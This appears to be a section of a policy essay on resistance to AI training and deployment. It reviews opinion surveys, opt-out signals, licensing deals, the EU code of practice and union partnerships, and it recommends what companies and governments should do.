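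Defenders also argue that elected governments can regulate AI or ban particular uses, so people who object should persuade voters. This argument is strong where a legislature has considered the question and made a decision, but weaker where the law is decades old and nobody voted on AI training. Consultation can give people a voice without settling the matter, as it did in Britain, where the government asked in 2024 and 2025 whether developers should be free to train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. Of those who answered its online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% chose the government's preferred option. Respondents were self-selected and many had a financial interest, so they did not represent the public.

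Organized groups that resist AI are often partly protecting their own income, but self-interest does not make a claim unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King Jr. belonged to the group whose rights they defended. AI companies are protecting their income too. Self-interest is a fair objection when a union claims to speak for everyone, since an actors' union doesn't represent viewers who would welcome cheaper films.

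The political theorist Robert Jubb argues that a government can have one kind of authority and lack another. AI deployment can be judged in the same way, rather than as simply legitimate or illegitimate. A chatbot may be legitimate for an adult who freely chooses it, while the illustrator whose work helped train it has good reason to object. A clerk may have no objection to the training data but a serious complaint about an employer who imposed the software without asking her.

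### What opinion surveys can test

Surveys can test whether widespread use of AI means that the public approves of its deployment, but they can't settle whether deployment is legitimate, because a majority can approve of an injustice.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were "more concerned than excited", up from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Another 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. Pew also surveyed people in 25 countries that year, and the median shares were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited.

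The share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose over the same period, from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025, according to Pew. Concern about AI had already reached 52% by August 2023 and stayed near that level while use nearly doubled. Only 10% of adults were more excited than concerned, so at least 24% of adults, or about seven in ten ChatGPT users, must have used it without feeling mainly excited about AI. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate surveys a few months apart, but people clearly can use AI without approving of it.

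Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 artists. Nine disliked generative AI, and two of those nine still used it occasionally.

Someone worried about fraud would give Pew the same answer as someone angry about copyright, and neither necessarily wants to stop AI, so these results don't show that half of Americans support the resistance. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI faster with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose faster development, which suggests much more support for regulating AI than for speeding it up. But Gallup did not offer a ban as an option or say how much slower development would be.

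The surveys also give limited support to the argument that people can rely on elected governments. In Pew's international survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Congress can regulate AI even if people distrust it, but those who do have less reason to wait for it to act.

AI has advanced a great deal since these 2025 surveys, so they are better evidence that use and concern can coexist than of what people think now. National averages also hide differences between groups. Taylor and colleagues cite an American survey in which women and transgender, non-binary and disabled people had significantly more negative attitudes to AI than dominant social groups. A majority could therefore approve of a product even though many of the people with most to lose from it had good reason to object.

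## How AI companies have responded, and what they should do

AI companies' most limited response to resistance has been to filter out bad data and carry on. They have also let people opt out, asked their permission first, paid them, disclosed what they trained on, and shared decisions with those affected. They often respond to film studios in one way and to illustrators in another.

### Filtering and carrying on

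A company that only filters out poisoned pages treats them as a technical fault. It adds a detector to its curation pipeline, excludes the worst sources and keeps crawling. It can do this without anyone's agreement, and a careful developer would do it even without protests. Filtering may keep an artist's altered pictures out of the model, but it does nothing for people who want payment or a say, and it gives determined opponents a reason to make poison that is harder to detect.

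Filters also catch only what a developer chooses to look for. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sony's AI research division, cites a study that found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of captioned images. Developers who can detect watermarks could probably detect many of those notices too.

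### The opt-out tool that OpenAI promised

OpenAI has let website owners block its training crawler since 2023. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) conceded that this was incomplete, since many creators don't control the websites where their work appears. An illustrator can block the crawler from her own site, but not from a fan's page that has a copy of her drawing. OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager, which it hoped to have ready by 2025. It would let her register the drawing itself and say whether OpenAI could train on it, and OpenAI would then look for copies across its sources.

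One musician complained at once that the offer ignored the work OpenAI had already scraped, according to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*. OpenAI last gave an update in August 2024, when it said the tool was still in development, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). The deadline passed, and by late 2026 there was still no sign of a launch.

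OpenAI had said the tool would require "cutting-edge machine learning research". That is plausible for recognizing a melody or a paraphrased passage, and any such tool also has to stop people from registering work they don't own. But finding near-identical pictures is much easier, and developers already do it to remove duplicates. OpenAI could probably have released a version for images alone.

Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models trained on licensed data, objected to the opt-out approach as a whole. He told TechCrunch that most creators "will never even hear about it", but that it would still be used to defend the use of their work. An opt-out can protect only the future work of people who know about it and have time to use it, and it offers them no payment.

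### One refusal for every crawler

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler opt-out. Until then, website owners who wanted to opt out of AI training had to list each company's crawler in their robots.txt file (CNA, *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, 2026). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes a single instruction for all of the crawlers.

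Site owners address rules in robots.txt to crawlers by name. Kelley, who works at Anthropic, invented a name that stands for a purpose, AI training, rather than for any crawler. Owners write ordinary rules under that name. The proposal's own example refuses training on a whole site except its press kit, according to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognize, but it can already read rules addressed to a name. An existing ban on all crawlers doesn't count as a refusal, so every owner who wants to refuse training has to add the new rule.

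None of the companies Sasson discusses had started to honour the opt-out signal by 1 November. OpenAI promises to do so "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, but in *Fair use benefits everyone*, published the same day, it argues that it doesn't need permission. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the companies' timetables differ and that publishers will depend on voluntary compliance.

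The companies will also apply the signal differently. At Google it will cover grounding, in which a chatbot looks up web pages to support an answer, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. A site that relies on those tags and misses the announcement will no longer be opted out of Microsoft's AI uses.

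For many publishers, the signal covers the wrong use. Google will treat it like its existing opt-out, Google-Extended, which doesn't apply to the AI-written answers in Google Search (Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026). A newspaper may care more about those answers than about training, because they can reduce visits to its site. Google has been testing a separate control for these answers since July, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026).

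The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has been trying to settle these distinctions since January 2025. Its AI Preferences group hoped to finish by that September, but its final call for comments drew unexpected objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group then cut back the disputed terms. The August 2026 version of Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus.

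*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" means and has provisionally defined "search". It is still arguing about what to call a model's use of a page while answering a question. Kelley's proposal borrows the training definition but has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks it could become the standard in practice because of who supports it. She finds the proposal's lack of a choice about search notable because two of the four companies run almost all web search.

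### Sora 2 and permission to use characters

OpenAI moved much faster when film studios objected. It released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Users could make videos of well-known cartoon characters unless the owner opted out. Owners had to ask OpenAI to block particular characters or videos and could not opt out all their work at once, according to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025).

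OpenAI's policy of allowing copyrighted characters in its video app Sora lasted about a week, according to Gizmodo's *You Can't Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI's Sora Anymore*. In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners control over how users could generate their characters, "including not at all", and said the company would try sharing revenue with those who agreed. He compared the change to the app's opt-in system for people's likenesses. But OpenAI acted on videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after their families and an actors' union protested, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

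OpenAI's block on copyrighted characters in Sora 2 limited what users could generate but didn't change what the model had been trained on. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that blocking a character may be easier than removing it from the training data, which helps explain why OpenAI could act within days. OpenAI probably also acted quickly because studios own famous characters and can afford to sue. A filter based on names does little for illustrators whose subjects have no names, such as a drawing of a heron.

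A share of one product's revenue is worth nothing once the company drops the product, as OpenAI did with Sora. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney was to receive stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, instead of a cash fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Three months later, OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. The Disney deal ended with no money exchanged, a source told Axios for *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora closed on 26 April, though The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that it may return.

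Asking people for permission before training on their work gives those who want protection the most of what they want. YouTube partly adopted this approach in December 2024, when it let creators choose whether outside companies could train on their videos. The setting is off by default, but it doesn't cover training by Google, which owns YouTube.

### Why one yes or no is too coarse

Many creators can't express what they want in a single answer. An illustrator might let a school use her drawing of a heron in a worksheet but refuse to let a gun maker use it in an advertisement. Songs are harder still, because the singer, songwriter, producer, record label and publisher may all have rights in them. Creators also care about their style and voice, which copyright mostly doesn't cover.

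Hutiri and colleagues argue that creators should be able to set conditions when a company trains a model, when a user generates something with it, and when the user distributes the result. Consent to training is the bluntest of these controls, because the creator has to trust the developer indefinitely. The developer can also train later models on synthetic data from the first, and then it no longer needs the original work.

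One proposal is to check permissions at the moment of generation. Suppose a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. One program identifies the song and the singer in the request, and another looks them up in a registry of permissions. Under the terms in the example, which are based on a real pilot scheme, Grimes lets people use her voice with their own songs but not with someone else's, so the system refuses. It would also refuse because the song isn't in the registry, and anything unregistered is off limits. Owners could change their terms, withdraw consent and receive payment each time someone used their work.

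This design has not been tested, and it depends on users naming what they want. Someone who describes Grimes's voice without naming her might get something close to it, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can consent for a whole genre. The paper also warns that famous artists would benefit most, because users ask for them by name. Sony owns one of the largest record companies, so it would gain from a system that charges for such requests.

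Most people won't fill in a long list of conditions. Vincent suggests that, for now, people mainly need to consider who can use their content and chatbot conversations for training, retrieval (looking things up to answer a question) or evaluation (testing models). Asking about these three uses would be a reasonable start for a website. Music and voices could have more detailed conditions, because an industry already exists to manage them.

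### Paying for licences

OpenAI licensed part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023, before any major newspaper had sued it. It then signed agreements with Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and Le Monde. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times at least $20 million a year. Neither publisher had sued its partner, though the lawsuits against other companies presumably raised the prices.

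These licences satisfy owners who want better terms, but AI companies rarely offer them to people who publish on the open web. OpenAI stated in 2024 that it did not seek paid partnerships for purely public information. Under that policy, it would pay a newspaper for its private archive but not an illustrator for drawings she has to show publicly to find clients.

Publishers also differ in whether they ask authors before licensing their work to AI companies. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year AI training licence worth $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher. Authors could refuse, and the children's author Daniel Kibblesmith did so publicly. That same year, academics complained that Taylor & Francis had licensed their work to Microsoft without telling them.

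Two stock-image companies pay large numbers of contributors for the use of their pictures in AI training. Shutterstock set up a fund in 2022 for people whose pictures it licenses for this purpose. Adobe pays a bonus to contributors whose pictures helped train Firefly, its image generator, based on how many pictures they supplied and how often customers licensed them. Some Adobe contributors still objected, because Adobe had trained on their pictures before announcing the bonus and gave them no way to opt out.

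Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025, lets website owners state their licence terms in a file that robots.txt points to. The terms can require credit, a subscription, or a fee each time a crawler takes a page or a model uses it in an answer. A non-profit collective offers to negotiate for everyone who joins. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium supported RSL at its launch, but no large AI developer did.

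In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a pay-per-crawl system that can withhold a web page until the crawler's operator agrees to pay. The server answers the crawler's request with a "payment required" code and a price, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site's owner. At a tenth of a cent per page, an illustrator with 200 pages would earn $9.60 a year if four companies copied her whole site every month. A news site with a million pages would earn $48,000 on the same terms. The system can charge only crawlers it recognizes, and it collects nothing when a developer gets the page from an archive.

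### Disclosure and the European code

People can't negotiate over training, or check whether a company respected their refusal, unless they know what data the company used. Most companies have strong reasons to keep this secret. Rivals could copy their methods, and copyright owners could use the information to sue them. A company that discloses more than its competitors may be sued first.

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list their main datasets and the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. Newspapers will probably be on that list, but an individual illustrator's site will probably be too small to appear.

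The Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the right of owners to refuse text and data mining. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its copyright chapter commits companies that sign it to:

- write and carry out a copyright policy
- avoid bypassing paywalls and other technical barriers, and exclude websites that authorities have identified as persistent pirates
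- follow robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable refusals
- take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected work
- give copyright owners a contact point and handle their complaints

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that didn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. So an opt-out from AI training that companies honor only as a courtesy in the United States can be legally binding in Europe. Wolters Kluwer's *Open AI's vison for a social contract* similarly pointed out that OpenAI presented Media Manager as part of its mission although EU law already required companies to respect opt-outs.

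The code's main weakness is that its promises about crawling cover crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it, but barely address ready-made datasets that someone else collected. Smaller developers get much of their web data from such datasets.

### Giving affected groups a say

Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, announced a partnership in December 2023. Microsoft agreed to teach union leaders about AI, take workers' views into account when developing it, and work with the federation on public policy. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its employees tried to unionize.

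Microsoft's neutrality toward union organizing has produced the most concrete results. Staff at ZeniMax, a games company Microsoft owns, had already unionized under an earlier neutrality agreement. They won an enforceable rule that the company must notify the union if AI may affect their work and bargain over the effects on request. Microsoft's promise to listen to workers when developing AI is much harder to enforce, and its partnership with unions gives them no power to stop a product.

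In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy in New York to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, so the funding comes to less than $60 per teacher. The union argues that teachers should help decide how schools use the technology. Critics see the funding as a cheap way for the companies to win customers, and worry that a union will find it harder to oppose products whose makers fund its training. Teachers could test these criticisms by checking whether the academy also trains them to reject a tool, and whether the union publishes the terms of the funding.

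Some artists have gone further and set up organizations to control their own data. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust for which 15 British choirs recorded a dataset. The choirs agreed to AI training, and a steward looks after the data. But the choirs don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition it was made for. TRANSFER, an artists' cooperative, votes on its affairs every quarter and shares out a commission on sales. Its members can withdraw a work from the archive, but they could not withdraw it from a model already trained on it.

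Perry and colleagues conclude that creators need a say over the model as well as the data. That would satisfy people who object to having no voice, and could include a right to refuse a particular use. But taking part requires a lot of time, and Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid work tends to fall on whoever can afford to do it.

### What AI companies should do

Companies should begin by honouring refusals and letting an independent auditor check that they do. They should apply the shared signal to every dataset they use, including those they buy or get from Common Crawl, and look for new refusals before each training run. They should also accept refusals in older formats so that owners don't have to learn a new one. The auditor could then pick 1,000 websites that had refused and search the training data for pages copied after the refusal. If the auditor found none, the company could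 say with 95% confidence that it had ignored fewer than about 0.3% of such refusals. For artists who doubt that companies respect opt-outs, this would be a better answer than another promise.

A company that honors refusals could fall behind rivals that ignore them and build better models. The risk is small for most pages, since other data can replace them. It is larger for news and finance, where Hutiri and colleagues report that refusals are especially common. A company can license those sources, and if all four large companies keep their promise, none will fall behind the others. Developers that have promised nothing could still gain an advantage, which is a reason for governments to make the rule binding.

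Companies should get permission before they let users imitate a named living artist, a performer's voice or a particular character. A company can switch to such a rule in days, as OpenAI did with Sora. Users will sometimes get around the rule by describing the person instead, but it still makes imitation harder than typing a name. The rule should exempt parody and criticism, or rights holders could use it to silence people who mock them.

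Payment is harder. Licensing the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement at HarperCollins's price would cost about $2.4 billion for three years, which the largest developers could afford but a start-up could not. A collecting society could solve this by charging a share of revenue, as such societies often do for music. At 1%, a start-up with sales of $5 million would pay $50,000.

Dividing the money among millions of people is harder than raising it. The table compares HarperCollins's offer with two hypothetical funds, before administrative costs.

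| Source of payment | Rate | What one creator would get |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence | $2,500 per book to the author | $7,500 for three books |
| $100 million fund, split among the 103.8 million images in MONET | About $0.96 per image | About $193 for 200 drawings |
| $1 billion fund, split among Common Crawl's 250 billion pages | $0.004 per page | $2 for a blog with 500 pages |

Individual payments make sense for books and perhaps for pictures. For ordinary web pages, finding each owner would cost more than the payment. It would be better to spend the money on something the contributors share, such as grants for local reporting or for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Similarly, a quarter of France's levy on devices that can copy music and films goes to cultural projects. A blogger could fairly object that a grant to someone else doesn't pay her, and she should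 still be able to refuse to let AI companies use her work.

Companies should disclose the sources of their training data in a form that small creators can use. A search page where an illustrator could enter her web address would help her more than a list of the largest domains, and would reveal less to rivals than publishing the whole dataset. Such a page would also make lawsuits easier, so few companies will offer one unless the law requires them all to.

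None of this will satisfy people who want to stop AI, such as those behind Poison Fountain. Many creatives oppose its use in their field whatever the terms, as Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge. Companies will still need to defend their data. But some of the website owners who spread Poison Fountain's output may mainly object to crawlers that ignore their wishes, and better terms might persuade them to stop. Nobody has tested this. Companies should honour refusals even if doing so doesn't reduce poisoning.

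### What employers and governments have to decide

AI companies can't settle most disputes over jobs. OpenAI doesn't decide whether Yale replaces a clerk who retires, or whether a newspaper keeps its copy editors. Employers should tell staff before they introduce AI, bargain over its effects and say how they will share any savings. AI companies can help by keeping features that monitor individual employees off by default, though employers can turn them on.

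Governments have to decide questions in which companies have an obvious interest, such as whether training requires permission and what legal effect a refusal has. They can also help people who would never be paid under a licence. A copy editor who loses work to AI, but whose own work was not in the training data, needs retraining or income support, and it makes more sense to fund that through taxes than to wait for an AI company to offer it.

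Competition law is another obstacle that only governments can remove. Hollywood's writers could bargain together because US law treats them as employees. Freelance illustrators who agree on a minimum price for letting AI companies train on their work risk breaking antitrust law, because it generally treats them as competing businesses. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively over their working conditions. A similar US exemption covering AI licences would let illustrators negotiate as a group with AI companies.
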